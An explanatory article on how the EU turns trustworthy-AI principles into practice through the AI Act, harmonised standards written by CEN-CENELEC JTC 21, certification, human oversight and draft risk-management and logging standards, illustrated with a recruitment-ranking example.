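# Putting trustworthy AI into practice: technical standards, certification and meaningful human oversight

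## What is trustworthy AI, and which measures are meant to secure it?

Trustworthy AI is artificial intelligence that is lawful, ethical and robust. This definition comes from the High-Level Expert Group on AI, 52 people from industry, universities and civil society whom the European Commission brought together in 2018. In April 2019 the group presented its *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, which are not legally binding. Five years later the European Union adopted the AI Act, a binding regulation whose purposes include promoting "human-centric and trustworthy" AI (Article 1).

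Neither document specifies exactly what a developer should build or what an outsider should check. Several measures are meant to fill that gap. Technical standards set out detailed requirements and test methods. Through certification, an independent body tells buyers and the public that a product or organisation meets a standard. Human oversight lets people correct or stop a system in use. Research that combines computer science with law, psychology and other fields helps to design these measures and test whether they work.

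### The guidelines of 2019

The expert group started from four principles: respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness, and explicability, which means roughly that people can find out how a system works and why it produced a result. From these it derived seven requirements, which the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019) page summarises:

- **Human agency and oversight:** people can make informed decisions, and someone can supervise the system.
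- **Technical robustness and safety:** the system is accurate, reliable and secure, with a fallback plan for when something goes wrong.
- **Privacy and data governance:** the organisation protects personal data and controls the quality of its data and access to it.
- **Transparency:** the organisation can trace and explain the system's decisions, and people know when they are dealing with a machine.
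- **Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness:** the system avoids unfair bias and is accessible to people with disabilities.
- **Societal and environmental well-being:** developers consider the effects on society, other living beings and future generations.
- **Accountability:** someone answers for the outcomes, auditors can examine the system, and people it harms can obtain redress.

The group also proposed technical methods for meeting the requirements, including building limits on behaviour into a system's architecture, designing for legal and ethical requirements from the start, explaining outputs, and testing. Its non-technical methods included regulation, codes of conduct, standards, certification, internal governance, education, and consultation with the people affected. The group wanted the teams that design, test and buy AI to reflect the diversity of its users, partly so that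 they would notice problems a uniform team might miss. It recommended certification because most people cannot examine an AI system for themselves, but added that a certificate can never replace responsibility.

In 2019 the group named the main measures, but only as types of method. It did not write the standards or say what a certifier should test.

### Why principles were not enough

For example, a software company might develop a system that ranks job applicants and sell it to an employer. The employer's recruiters would see a ranked list of everyone who has applied for a post and decide whom to interview.

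The company's engineers know that the system should be fair. Suppose that 200 men and 200 women apply, that 40 of the men and 20 of the women meet the job's requirements, and that recruiters will read the top 60 applications. If the system puts the 60 qualified people at the top, it treats qualified men and women alike, but shortlists 20% of the men and only 10% of the women. If the engineers equalised the rates at 15%, ten women who do not meet the requirements would replace ten qualified men. Each shortlist is fair by one reasonable definition and unfair by another. When the proportion of qualified applicants differs between groups, no ranking can shortlist exactly the qualified people and also shortlist both groups at the same rate. And if the company used past hiring records to decide who counts as "qualified", the calculation may reproduce past discrimination.

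Even an inspector who visits the company cannot check whether its AI system is "fair", because the word does not specify which measure to use, how large a difference is acceptable, or which data to test on.

Mittelstadt (2019), in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*, made the general case. By then at least 84 initiatives had published ethical principles for AI, and many had converged on a set close to the classic principles of medical ethics. Mittelstadt, a researcher at the Oxford Internet Institute, argued that principles work in medicine because of conditions that AI development lacks:

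- Doctors share the aim of serving the patient and have legal duties to do so, whereas a private developer's first duty is to shareholders.
- Medicine has a long professional history from which it has built up detailed norms of good conduct.
- It has tested ways of turning principles into daily practice, such as ethics committees and licensing.
- It can hold people to account through malpractice law and the loss of a licence.

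Mittelstadt calls "fairness" and "dignity" essentially contested concepts, a term from philosophy for concepts that people can sincerely and rationally interpret in conflicting ways. People can therefore agree on the word without noticing that they disagree about its meaning until someone has to build something. On this view, better engineering will not settle which of the two fair shortlists above to use, so somebody has to choose between them and justify the choice.

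Mittelstadt answers the objection that hospitals and drug companies also face commercial pressure by arguing that they operate under strict regulation that protects patients. This reply supports the case for law more than the case against principles. So does the paper's empirical evidence, which concerns professional codes in general. In one study, the code of ethics of the Association for Computing Machinery, a large professional body, had little effect on the decisions of software engineers and students. A meta-analysis found that merely having a code made no discernible difference to unethical behaviour. Codes had an effect only where organisations embedded them in their culture and enforced them.

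Mittelstadt thought stronger legal accountability for AI was unlikely in the near term, but the AI Act has made that forecast out of date. The lack of methods is a more lasting problem. The SE-ML researchers, who study good software engineering practice for machine learning, analysed the EU guidelines and found that they did not specify actions for the people who build systems. To fill the gap, they extracted 14 practices from the literature. More recently, the workshop report *Advancing Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* described the principles as well established but still difficult to translate into daily operations, particularly in healthcare and law.

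Mittelstadt also warns against expecting standards to settle ethical disputes, because reducing a dispute to something computable can make it shallow. An inspector needs a fixed measure of fairness, but a committee that chooses one takes a side in a political disagreement, perhaps without involving the people affected.

### The expert group's own answer

The expert group's guidelines included a draft list of questions, which organisations tried out in the second half of 2019. The final version, the High-Level Expert Group on AI's *The Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (ALTAI)* (2020), turns each of the seven requirements into questions that an organisation answers about its own system. According to the web version, *The Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, the group shortened the list after the pilot, used fewer adjectives open to interpretation,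 and separated legal obligations from recommendations.

Many of the questions are concrete. Has the organisation trained the people who oversee the system? Is there a "stop button" or another safe way to abort an operation? Are there procedures to keep users from relying on the system too much? The group also asks whether the developers considered other definitions of fairness before choosing theirs, whether they consulted the communities affected, and whether they measure fairness by the definition they chose. It advises putting the questions to a team of developers, data scientists, lawyers, buyers, managers and the front-line staff who will use the system.

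This is real progress for the company with the ranking system, because its engineers now know that they must choose a definition of fairness and defend it. They still do not know which definition to choose, or how big a gap between men and women is too big. It helps an inspector less, because a "yes" to the question about over-reliance shows that a procedure exists but not whether it changes how recruiters behave. The company also assesses itself, and the group did not guarantee that a system assessed with the list would meet the seven requirements.

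### What the AI Act adds

The AI Act imposes legal duties that serve some of the same aims and vary with the risk. The European Commission's *AI Act* page sets out four levels of risk. The highest covers nine prohibited practices, including social scoring and emotion recognition in workplaces. High-risk systems come next and may go on the market if they meet detailed requirements. A third group, which includes chatbots, carries transparency duties, such as telling people that they are talking to a machine. Most other systems, such as spam filters, face no specific requirements under the Act. Separate rules cover general-purpose models, which can serve many uses.

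Software that sorts CVs for recruitment is one of the Commission's own examples of a high-risk use, so the ranking system falls into the second level. Its maker must:

- manage risks throughout the system's life;
- control the quality of the data used for training and testing;
- keep technical documentation;
- make the system record events automatically in logs;
- give the buyer usable instructions;
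- design the system so that people can oversee it;
- achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity.

These duties do not yet apply, because the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed them.

The Act's requirements for high-risk systems only partly match the 2019 guidelines. They do not cover environmental well-being, and the Act leaves the diversity of development teams to voluntary codes of conduct.

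The Act assigns duties to two main roles. The software company is the provider, which develops the system, or has someone develop it, and puts it on the market under its own name. The provider has most of the duties. Under Article 16, it must put the system through a conformity assessment before selling it, draw up a declaration that the system complies, and affix the CE marking, which shows that a product meets EU rules. The employer is the deployer, the organisation that uses the system in its work. It must follow the provider's instructions and, under Article 26, assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support".

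This split matters because the provider and the employer each have information the other lacks. The provider knows how it trained and tested the system, but not how rushed a particular recruitment office is. The employer knows its recruiters and applicants, but may not know much about why the system ranked one applicant above another.

The Act supplies much of the enforcement that Mittelstadt found missing, but not all of the precision. For example, it requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy without giving a number that an engineer can test against. The EU's legislators left most of that detail to technical standards.

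### Who checks whom

People often use the words for checking interchangeably, though they refer to different activities by different organisations.

| Activity | Who does it | What they do | In the recruitment example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standardisation | Experts in a standards body | Agree on a document with requirements or methods | A committee agrees how to measure a ranking system's errors for different groups |
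| Conformity assessment | The provider, a customer or an independent body | Show whether a system or organisation meets stated requirements | The software company checks its system against the Act and records the results |
| Certification | An independent certification body | Assesses a product, process or organisation against a standard and confirms in writing that it complies | A certifier examines the company or its product and issues a certificate, which the employer can ask to see |
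| Accreditation | A national accreditation body | Confirms that a certification body is competent | Assessors examine the certifier's staff and methods, not the ranking system |

Certification is thus one form of conformity assessment, and a company can complete an assessment without any certificate. The Act lets providers of recruitment systems, such as the ranking system, carry out the assessment themselves, so no outsider has to examine the product before it goes on sale. For some other products, the law requires a notified body, an assessor that an EU state has designated.

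A certificate may cover the ranking system itself or the company's management system, meaning the policies, roles and procedures through which it controls its work. A management system certificate doesn't show that the ranking system works well, because a well-run company can still sell a poor one.

### Approving a decision and supervising a system

All of these checks concern the system or the organisation behind it, whereas human oversight concerns what happens once recruiters are using the system. The expert group distinguished three oversight roles. A "human-in-the-loop" can intervene in every decision cycle. A "human-on-the-loop" can intervene during design and monitors the system in operation. A "human-in-command" oversees the system's activity as a whole and can decide not to use it.

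These phrases are widely and loosely used. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, propose a clearer test, asking whether the system would produce its decision if the person did nothing. The person is a gate if it would not, and a switch if it would. The difference can look small on a screen. A system that acts only once someone approves has a gate. A system that gives someone thirty seconds to object and then acts has a switch, so its decision takes effect even if that person is away.

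The same recruiter can be a gate for some applicants and a switch for others. Suppose nobody gets an interview until a recruiter has read and approved their application. The recruiter is a gate for the 60 people at the top of the list. The other 340 receive an automatic rejection when the post closes, and nobody looks at their applications unless the recruiter scrolls down, so for them the recruiter is at most a switch. The employer could truthfully state that a person approves every interview, even though the software in effect rejects 85% of the applicants.

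The timing of oversight also matters. A manager who reviews rejection figures monthly can have the settings changed for the next vacancy, but this does not help applicants the system has already rejected.

Baum and Laux stress that people in either role also need the capacity, information and authority to use their position. A recruiter who must approve every interview but has two minutes for the whole list will approve everyone on it. A required click is therefore not enough for meaningful human review, in which a person examines an individual decision and can and does influence the outcome. Someone overseeing the running system must likewise be able to notice that something is wrong and then override the system, replacing its output with a different decision.

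## How does a technical standard acquire legal force, and who writes it?

A technical standard begins as a private document that companies can ignore. In the EU, it acquires legal force when the European Commission publishes a reference to it in the Official Journal, the EU's gazette. From then on, a company that follows the standard is presumed to meet the legal requirements it covers, unless someone shows otherwise. Only a harmonised standard, meaning a European standard written at the Commission's request to support an EU law, can give companies this "presumption of conformity".

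Since 1985, the EU has regulated goods by putting "essential requirements" into law and leaving the technical detail to standards bodies. This method has produced more than 3,600 harmonised standards in three decades, according to *For a standardisation governance act* (2024), a paper from the European consumers' organisation BEUC. The standards typically cover subjects such as the strength of a toy or the guard on a machine. Much of the dispute about AI standards arises because the AI Act uses the same method in a law that also protects fundamental rights, such as the right not to suffer discrimination.

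### From request to citation

The European Commission described the procedure for AI in February 2026, in a reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about the EU's institutions. It has six steps:

1. The Commission sends a request to a European standards body. For AI it chose two, the European Committee for Standardisation (CEN) and the European Committee for Electrotechnical Standardisation (CENELEC). Both are private organisations whose members are the national standards bodies.
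2. A committee drafts the text. CEN and CENELEC had already set up Joint Technical Committee 21, or JTC 21, for AI in June 2021. National standards bodies appoint its experts, who work by consensus.
3. CEN and CENELEC put the finished draft out to public enquiry. Anyone with an interest may comment, but the comments go through the national members.
4. The national members hold a Formal Vote on the final text, and CEN and CENELEC ratify it.
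5. The Commission assesses the standard against the AI Act and against its own request.
6. If the standard passes, the Commission cites it in the Official Journal, and the presumption of conformity begins.

Seven Commission officials have registered with JTC 21 as observers, five of them from the AI Office unit that supervises the Act's implementation. They explain the law to the experts and comment on drafts, but they have no vote and do not write the text. In February 2025 about a dozen officials reviewed every draft standard. They found problems with how detailed the technical requirements were, how the standards fitted together, and what each one covered.

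The Commission plans to use a checklist that it agreed with CEN and CENELEC for the final assessment. A standard should be clear enough to leave no room for arbitrary choices, and its tests should be reproducible. It should also be consistent with EU legislation without interpreting it.

It is hard to see how a standard on fairness could do all of this. In the recruitment example with two rival shortlists, a standard that required the system to shortlist men and women at equal rates would spare the engineers an arbitrary choice, but the committee would have decided what the law means by bias. If the standard only required the company to pick a suitable measure and record its reasons, the committee would not have made that decision, but the engineers would still face an arbitrary choice.

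The Commission can reject a standard. For example, it ruled that ISO/IEC 42001, an existing international standard for AI management systems, was unsuitable for meeting the Act's requirement for a quality management system. It concluded that the standard was based on a different understanding of risk and had a different overall objective.

### What the presumption is worth

Without a cited standard, the company that makes the ranking system has to decide for itself what level of accuracy is "appropriate". If an authority later disagrees, the company has to defend both its interpretation and its product. With a cited standard on accuracy, the company could run the standard's tests and keep the results, and the authority would have to show that the system was still not accurate enough.

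The company may still use another method and prove that it complies. But the European Ombudsman points out in *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* (2025), a letter to the Commission's president, that following harmonised standards can in practice be the only way for a company to demonstrate compliance.

The presumption of conformity covers only what the standard covers, so following a quality management standard creates no presumption that the product ranks people accurately.

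Standards can also determine whether an outsider examines a product. Some EU product laws let manufacturers assess their own products, without a notified body, if they apply harmonised standards. Under Article 43 of the AI Act, as amended in 2026, a manufacturer whose product contains a high-risk AI system may use that option only if it has also applied harmonised standards covering all the Act's technical requirements for such systems. The Commission's own specifications, where they exist, can replace the standards. If neither covers a requirement, the manufacturer has to pay for an outside assessment it could otherwise have avoided.

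### If a standard is missing or inadequate

Article 41 of the Act lets the Commission write "common specifications" itself and adopt them as EU law. A provider that follows them gets the same presumption of conformity. The Commission may write common specifications if, for example, the standards bodies refuse its request, miss the deadline, or deliver standards that do too little to address fundamental rights. There must also be no suitable standard already published in the Official Journal or about to be.

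CEN and CENELEC missed their deadlines, so the European Commission has for some time had grounds to consider adopting common specifications. It told the Ombudsman that it was not planning to do so "at this stage" because it valued the expertise and consensus that standardisation brings. It might issue guidance to fill the gaps in the meantime, and it would reconsider common specifications if the finished standards failed its assessment. Guidance would help a company understand the law, but it carries no presumption of conformity.

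After the Commission has cited a standard, the European Parliament or a member state can formally object that the standard does not entirely satisfy the requirements it is meant to cover. The Commission then decides whether to keep, restrict or withdraw the citation. This is a weak check on the Commission, because it rules on objections to standards it has itself approved. Parliament can make the Commission reconsider a standard but cannot veto it.

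### The missed deadlines

The Commission sent its first request in May 2023, a year before the EU adopted the Act, and set a deadline of April 2025, which CEN and CENELEC missed. According to the European Parliament research service's *AI Act – Implementation timeline* (Marcelin, 2026), the Commission updated the request in June 2025 to reflect the final Act and extended the deadline to August, but CEN and CENELEC missed that too.

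In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC decided to speed up work on AI standards by skipping the Formal Vote on drafts that received a positive result at the public enquiry. Drafts can change in response to comments, so without the Formal Vote, national members lose their chance to accept or reject the revised text.

Despite the shortcut, the work remained behind schedule. In February 2026 the Commission told the Ombudsman that it was concerned about the delay and had urged CEN and CENELEC to deal with the difficulties inside JTC 21. The first standard to be cited was EN 18286, which covers quality management systems for organisations that provide AI systems. Its citation came in October 2026, about 41 months after the original request and 18 months after the original deadline. Ingenieros.es, a Spanish engineering portal, reported in *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026)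 that the Commission announced the citation on 19 October.

As of that month, JTC 21 was still developing the rest of the requested standards, including the one on human oversight. A provider can therefore get a presumption of conformity for how it organises its work, but not yet for any technical property of its system.

Standards for general-purpose models, such as the large language models behind chatbots, are even further behind. Marcelin notes that the Commission had not requested any by October 2026. The Commission instead points developers of these models to a code of practice. It presents the code as a practical tool comparable to a harmonised standard, but following the code does not create a presumption of conformity.

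### How the delay changed the law

Under the original Act, the rules for most high-risk systems would have applied from 2 August 2026, and those for high-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, a year later. By early 2026 it was clear that companies would have to meet the first deadline with almost none of the standards in place.

The EU responded with an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI (Regulation (EU) 2026/1744), which postponed the dates. The rules for systems in the Act's list of high-risk uses, which includes recruitment, now apply from 2 December 2027, a delay of 16 months. The rules for AI in regulated products apply from 2 August 2028, a delay of 12 months.

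Marcelin dates the EU's adoption of this law to 29 May 2026, but the Official Journal records Parliament's position on 16 June and the Council's decision on 29 June. The regulation is dated 8 July, was published on 24 July and entered into force on 27 July, six days before the original rules would have taken effect.

In the preamble, the legislators give the late standards as a main reason for the postponement. They say companies would have faced much higher costs because no standards, common specifications or alternative guidance were ready. They also blame the member states, many of which were late in setting up supervisory authorities and arrangements for conformity assessment. Standards delivered on time might therefore not have prevented the postponement.

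Still, the episode shows how much the Act depends on documents that are formally optional. The original law did not make a provider's duties conditional on a standard. When the standards did not arrive, Parliament and the Council could have told companies to interpret the requirements for themselves, but they decided this would cost too much.

The postponement also reduces the number of systems that the rules will cover. High-risk systems already on the market when the rules start to apply have a grace period until their design changes significantly. The legislators clarified in 2026 that this grace period covers a whole type and model. If the recruitment company sells its first copy in November 2027, it can go on selling identical copies in 2028 without meeting the new requirements. Software that companies update often may have to comply fully fairly soon, depending on what authorities count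 as a significant change.

The new dates are fixed, so the rules will apply even if standards are still missing. In October 2026 CEN and CENELEC had a little under 14 months to finish the standards that a recruitment provider would need, and the Commission had to complete its assessments in the same period. The amendment now also requires the Commission to request standards or similar documents that help companies comply with the AI Act and other product laws together. According to the preamble, these should build on the harmonised standards already cited under the AI Act, but only one has been cited so far.

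### Who sits on the committee

In July 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate influence on EU policy, complained to the Ombudsman about the Commission's handling of AI standards. It argued that standard-setting for AI "remains heavily unbalanced and dominated by a few large companies", and that the public could not find out whom the experts worked for. It wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations and to make consultants disclose their clients. It also asked for public minutes and working documents, and for a better balance of interests on the committee.

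The secrecy makes it hard to check whether large companies really dominate. JTC 21 keeps its membership list on an online platform for participants, and the list shows only which national standards body appointed each expert. An engineer from an American technology company who joined through the German standards body would appear only as a German appointee. Under the code of conduct, participants must not reveal who said what, or whom a speaker represents, without consent, unless the information is in the official minutes. Even the Commission department responsible for AI said it held no documents showing the experts' affiliations.

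Drafts are confidential too, so in effect people have to join the standards organisations to see how the rules are made. The *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), which the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) coordinates to keep outsiders informed, refers readers who want details of a standard to their national standards body. The European Commission (2025) similarly told Corporate Europe Observatory that data protection and copyright prevented wide publication of the minutes and the membership list, but that anyone could register with a national body and ask to take part.

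The only figures on who takes part come from a questionnaire that a JTC 21 task group launched in March 2025. According to the European Commission, civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and independents together made up more than half of the experts. This is modest evidence against the complaint. "Independents" could include consultants with industry clients, whom the Observatory wants to identify. A headcount is also a poor measure of influence, because a large company can pay an engineer to attend every meeting for three years and few charities can. The full results are on the same closed platform.

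Civil society has a real presence in JTC 21. EU law recognises four organisations that represent small businesses, consumers, environmental interests and workers in standardisation, and all four follow the committee's work. Small Business Standards chairs the working group responsible for the standards on risk management, quality management and conformity assessment. The trade union confederation leads the task group on inclusiveness, and the consumer body ANEC has experts in every working group. The environmental coalition ECOS mostly monitors. Other groups, such as the children's rights organisation 5Rights and Equinet, the network of European equality bodies, are also active.

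The EU pays for much of this. On average, it gives about €1.65 million a year to Small Business Standards, €1.37 million to ANEC, €833,000 to ECOS and €366,000 to the trade union confederation. These sums cover standardisation on every subject, from toys to machinery, so only part can go to AI. The Commission acknowledges that the organisations still struggle with the length and cost of the process and with a lack of standardisation skills.

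The Commission also defends the role of industry, arguing that turning a legal requirement into a test takes people who know how the systems work, and that companies will be the main users of the result. The Observatory had suggested rules like those for the Commission's own expert groups, whose members must declare that they have no conflict of interest. The Commission answered that such a rule would exclude every company that provides AI systems, and much of the expertise.

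That is a good argument against banning people with conflicts of interest, but it does not justify keeping the conflicts secret. An expert could disclose their employer and stay on the committee. On disclosure, the Commission said only that someone would have to assess its effect on the business model of CEN and CENELEC.

### Should private bodies settle questions of rights?

Some critics would object even to a balanced committee. In a 2021 analysis of the Commission's draft AI Act, the legal scholars Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius argued that much of the real rule-making would happen in standardisation. They doubted that private bodies with little experience of fundamental rights should make such value-laden choices, especially when the European Parliament cannot veto the resulting standards. BEUC also considers the European standardisation system ill-equipped to deal with AI's risks to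 consumers.

The Commission responds that private bodies supply technical detail while public institutions keep control of the law. The legislators set the requirements, the Commission monitors the drafting, and no standard has legal effect until the Commission has checked and cited it.

This is convincing only to the extent that the choices left to the committee are technical. Many are, such as how to record a system's events in a log, which engineers are well placed to decide and few citizens would want to vote on. But the European Ombudsman observed that CEN and CENELEC would also have to make "broader discretionary choices" about how to design and use high-risk systems so that they protect safety and fundamental rights. The choice between the two shortlists is one of these, and its consequences fall on applicants who have probably never heard of JTC 21.

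By its own account, the Commission has limited control over this kind of choice. It can check whether a standard followed the proper procedure and matches the law, but it may not interfere with the technical content of one that does both. Where the law requires only what is "appropriate", quite different standards could match it. The Commission can refuse to cite a standard, but the standards are already late and the rules have a fixed date, so each refusal would leave companies without guidance for longer. It would probably reject a standard with an obvious gap, but it seems less likely to reject one that makes a defensible though contested choice about fairness.

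Common specifications would give the choice to a public institution, the Commission, and member states would vote on them in committee. The Commission would need to find the technical expertise that it now gets from industry. It would also have to defend the result in public, which may be partly why it prefers to leave the drafting to others.

### Two judgments on the status of standards

The case for opening up the process draws on two judgments of the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court.

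In the first case, James Elliott Construction, an Irish builder had sued a supplier over crushed stone that damaged a building. The stone was supposed to meet a harmonised standard, and the Irish Supreme Court asked whether the Court of Justice could interpret that standard. In October 2016 the Court of Justice ruled that it could, because a harmonised standard forms part of EU law once the Commission publishes a reference to it in the Official Journal. A private body had written the standard, but the Commission had requested it, had to subject the work to "detailed monitoring", and had given it legal effect by citing it.

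If harmonised standards are law, people should be able to read them. Two non-profit organisations, Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know, asked the Commission for copies of four harmonised standards, but the Commission refused in order to protect the standards bodies' copyright. In March 2024 the Court decided in the organisations' favour, finding an overriding public interest in disclosure based on the rule of law and free access to the law. Standards bodies earn money by selling their documents, and Fortuna (2024) reported for Euronews that the ruling could curb this lucrative business.

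Corporate Europe Observatory argued that the same principles of openness should apply while a committee is still writing the standard. The European Commission disagreed, saying that a draft has no legal effect and so is not yet part of EU law, and that the 2024 judgment creates no right to see drafts, minutes or agendas. It added that it must refuse access to these documents because disclosure would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC.

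People can have good reasons to see a rule before it binds them, above all the chance to change it, even though the Commission is right that a draft is not law. The public enquiry lets them comment only after the committee has finished its draft, and without the minutes they cannot tell which alternatives the experts rejected or why. The Ombudsman noted in April 2026, in a letter published as *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, that the Court took no position on whether there might also be an overriding public interest in documents from the drafting process.

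### The Ombudsman's decision

The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, opened an inquiry into the Observatory's complaint in September 2025. The Commission had told the Observatory in January 2025 that it was not responsible for what the standards bodies produce or how they produce it. Anjinho initially found this difficult to reconcile with the case law.

The Commission then shifted its position. In its reply of February 2026, it accepted that it has a "central role" before, during and after the drafting, but maintained that the standards bodies are responsible for the technical content. By April the Ombudsman considered the questions about monitoring and inclusiveness largely clarified. Questions about transparency remained open, particularly about public access to agendas, minutes and the composition of JTC 21. Anjinho called a meeting to find out what legal means the Commission had to require more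 transparency.

The inquiry ended on 25 November 2026 with a finding of no maladministration. According to the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable, was working to increase civil society participation, and meaningfully reviewed the substance of standards before approving them. The finding about review rests mostly on the Commission's plans and interim checks, since it had by then taken only one AI standard through to citation.

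The Ombudsman nevertheless wanted more openness, and her office announced the outcome two days later in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026). She asked the Commission to use the means at its disposal to encourage the standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, "to increase the transparency of their procedures", and suggested ways to do so. The Observatory had wanted the Commission to go further and introduce rules on transparency and balanced membership.

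An Ombudsman's suggestions are not binding, and the Commission may not press the matter very hard, because it had already said in February that CEN and CENELEC are private organisations whose structure and rules of procedure are internal matters. It has some leverage, since it funds part of their work and decides what to request from them. The existing request for AI standards obliges them to report every six months on how they have involved small businesses and civil society, so the Commission could plausibly ask for more disclosure in its next request.

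## What do the standards ask of an AI developer?

Some AI standards cover an organisation, others its working processes, and others the measured performance of its product. Under an organisational standard, the company that makes the ranking system would name the people responsible for complying with the law and write down how they do it. Under a process standard for risk management, its engineers would work out how the ranking could harm applicants, reduce the harm and keep a file of their decisions. Under a performance standard, they would run the system on test applications and report a result, such as the share of qualified women it leaves off the shortlist.

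JTC 21, the European committee for AI standards, has made the most progress on organisational standards. EN 18286, on quality management, is published and cited, and drafts on risk management and logging went out for comment in May 2026. Its measurement standards are further behind. In February 2026, ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* reported that a draft on accuracy and robustness was almost ready for the Commission to review. JTC 21 has since reorganised the series, and StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* page lists accuracy as a separate part. DIN, the German standards body, opened its project for that part only in August, according to its own *AI trustworthiness framework* page.

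### Running the company: EN 18286

Article 17 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to have a quality management system, with procedures for designing and testing the product, handling data, monitoring the product after sale, reporting serious incidents and dealing with authorities. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) presents EN 18286 as a clearer way to show compliance with that article, and lists hiring among the high-risk uses.

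The first draft failed at the public enquiry that closed in January 2026 because too few national members voted for it, and those who did represented too small a share of the population. ETUC counted 1,288 comments on the draft. The committee revised the text, the members approved it in June, and the standards bodies now sell the published version. The draft of October 2025, much of which appears on CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026) page, shows the approach, though the revision may have changed details.

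The draft defines quality as meeting legal requirements. ISO 9001, the general standard for quality management, also includes meeting customers' expectations. An employer might be pleased with ranking software that saves its recruiters a week's work, and never learn about the good applicants it rejected. Under the draft's definition, the employer's satisfaction does not make the software a quality product.

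The company would have to find out which legal requirements apply to its system, keep them under review and write a strategy for meeting them. For each of the Act's technical requirements, it would choose whether to use a cited harmonised standard, a common specification, another standard or its own solution. In the draft's example, a maker of fall detectors relies on an in-house solution based on a detailed risk assessment. The ranking company would be in a similar position on accuracy, because there is no cited standard to choose.

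A note in the draft also suggests ways for a company to check whether it has dealt properly with risks to fundamental rights. The company could consult the people affected or organisations that represent them, test the system in real conditions, or ask independent experts to review it. These methods are optional, so the company could choose others.

### Managing risk as a cycle

The draft risk management standard, prEN 18228 ("prEN" marks a draft European standard), covers risks to people's health, safety and fundamental rights. According to CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), a preview of the draft, the standard is not meant for managing the risks that organisations themselves face. The method comes from product safety. A provider sets criteria for acceptable risk, looks for ways its system could cause harm, estimates and reduces the risks, and judges whether the remaining risk is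 acceptable. The provider continues to monitor the system after the sale and repeats the process throughout the system's life.

The provider should look for harms that could arise in normal use and in "reasonably foreseeable misuse", which the draft defines to cover both deliberate and accidental behaviour. In normal use, if past recruiters mostly hired people with unbroken careers, the ranking system could learn to place applicants with a career gap lower. A woman who spent four years caring for a child may then lose an interview she deserved. A recruiter might misuse the system by reading only the top 20 applications when the instructions specify 60, or by using software built for office jobs to rank nurses.

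The engineers then estimate the risk, which combines the probability of a harm with its severity. If their tests show that the system leaves 20% of all qualified applicants off the shortlist, but 50% of those with a career gap, they can use those rates as rough probabilities. Severity is harder to estimate, and the October draft of EN 18286 does not require a number for it. For fundamental rights, the draft lists factors to consider, including how many people the harm affects, whether anyone can put it right, and whether it falls on children or others at particular risk. One missed interview may be a modest harm, but the same applicant could miss 40 interviews if 40 employers use the same software.

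Article 9 of the Act sets the order in which a provider should control risks. The provider should first design the system to remove or reduce them as far as is technically feasible, then add safeguards against those it cannot eliminate, and then give the deployer the necessary information and, where appropriate, training. The ranking company should therefore first stop the model from using career gaps and check that the model does not infer them from employment dates. It could also show recruiters a random sample of low-ranked applications. A warning in the manual would not be enough if the company could have fixed the model.

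Suppose that after these changes the system still leaves out 25% of qualified applicants with a career gap. The company has to decide whether this is acceptable. The draft requires the company to set objective criteria for that decision but "does not specify acceptable risk levels".

Monitoring may show that the company has to go through the cycle again. For example, the share left out could rise to 40% if the software goes to an employer that attracts many people returning to work. Whether the company finds out depends partly on the records the system keeps.

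### What the system should record

Two draft standards would help providers meet the Act's logging requirement. The international draft, ISO/IEC 24970, covers AI systems in general. The European draft, prEN 18229-1, ties logging to the purposes of the Act.

In the November 2025 draft of the international standard, on CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025) page, a log entry can include an event's time, source, type and severity, as well as the data involved. When a recruiter moves an applicant from 75th place onto the shortlist, the system could record the time, the recruiter's account, the old and new positions, and that a person overrode the ranking. If the applicant who lost a place on the shortlist complains, an investigator can see that a recruiter made the change.

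Under the draft, a provider decides which events to log according to their risk, and must explain and justify its criteria in the technical documentation. The documentation must also cover privacy limits and what happens when the log's memory is full. The drafters accept that developers cannot fully know what is worth logging until the system is running, and that logging adds cost and can slow the system down.

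Privacy is especially hard to reconcile with bias checks in recruitment. A log that leaves out applicants' sex reveals less about them, but the company cannot tell from that log alone whether the system disadvantages women.

CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), a preview of the European draft, links types of event to the objectives of logging and adds special rules for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. It also incorporates content from ISO/IEC 24970, EN 18286 and prEN 18228, so a provider may need those three documents to follow it. The catalogue entry for ISO/IEC 24970 gave a publication date of June 2027, less than six months before the rules for recruitment systems apply.

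### Why ISO/IEC 42001 is not enough

A company may already follow ISO/IEC 42001, the management system standard published in December 2023 that the Commission found unsuitable for the Act. Under this standard, an organisation sets its own objectives for AI, assesses the risks, chooses controls and compares them against a catalogue in the standard. It must also assess how its AI systems could affect individuals and society.

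ISO's management standards differ from EN 18286 mainly in what they count as a risk. They define risk broadly as the effect of uncertainty, good or bad, and an organisation considers it in relation to its own objectives. The October draft of EN 18286 defines risk as the probability and severity of harm, including interference with people's fundamental rights. These definitions can lead to very different assessments. For example, an applicant who loses an interview through a software error will probably never find out, so they will not sue, and the employer will not cancel its contract with the software company. The risk to the company is small, but the applicant is harmed just as much as if they had known.

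The AI Act makes protecting applicants a duty, whereas under ISO/IEC 42001 a company can choose whether to make fairness to them one of its objectives. A company that did so might do much the same work as the Act requires.

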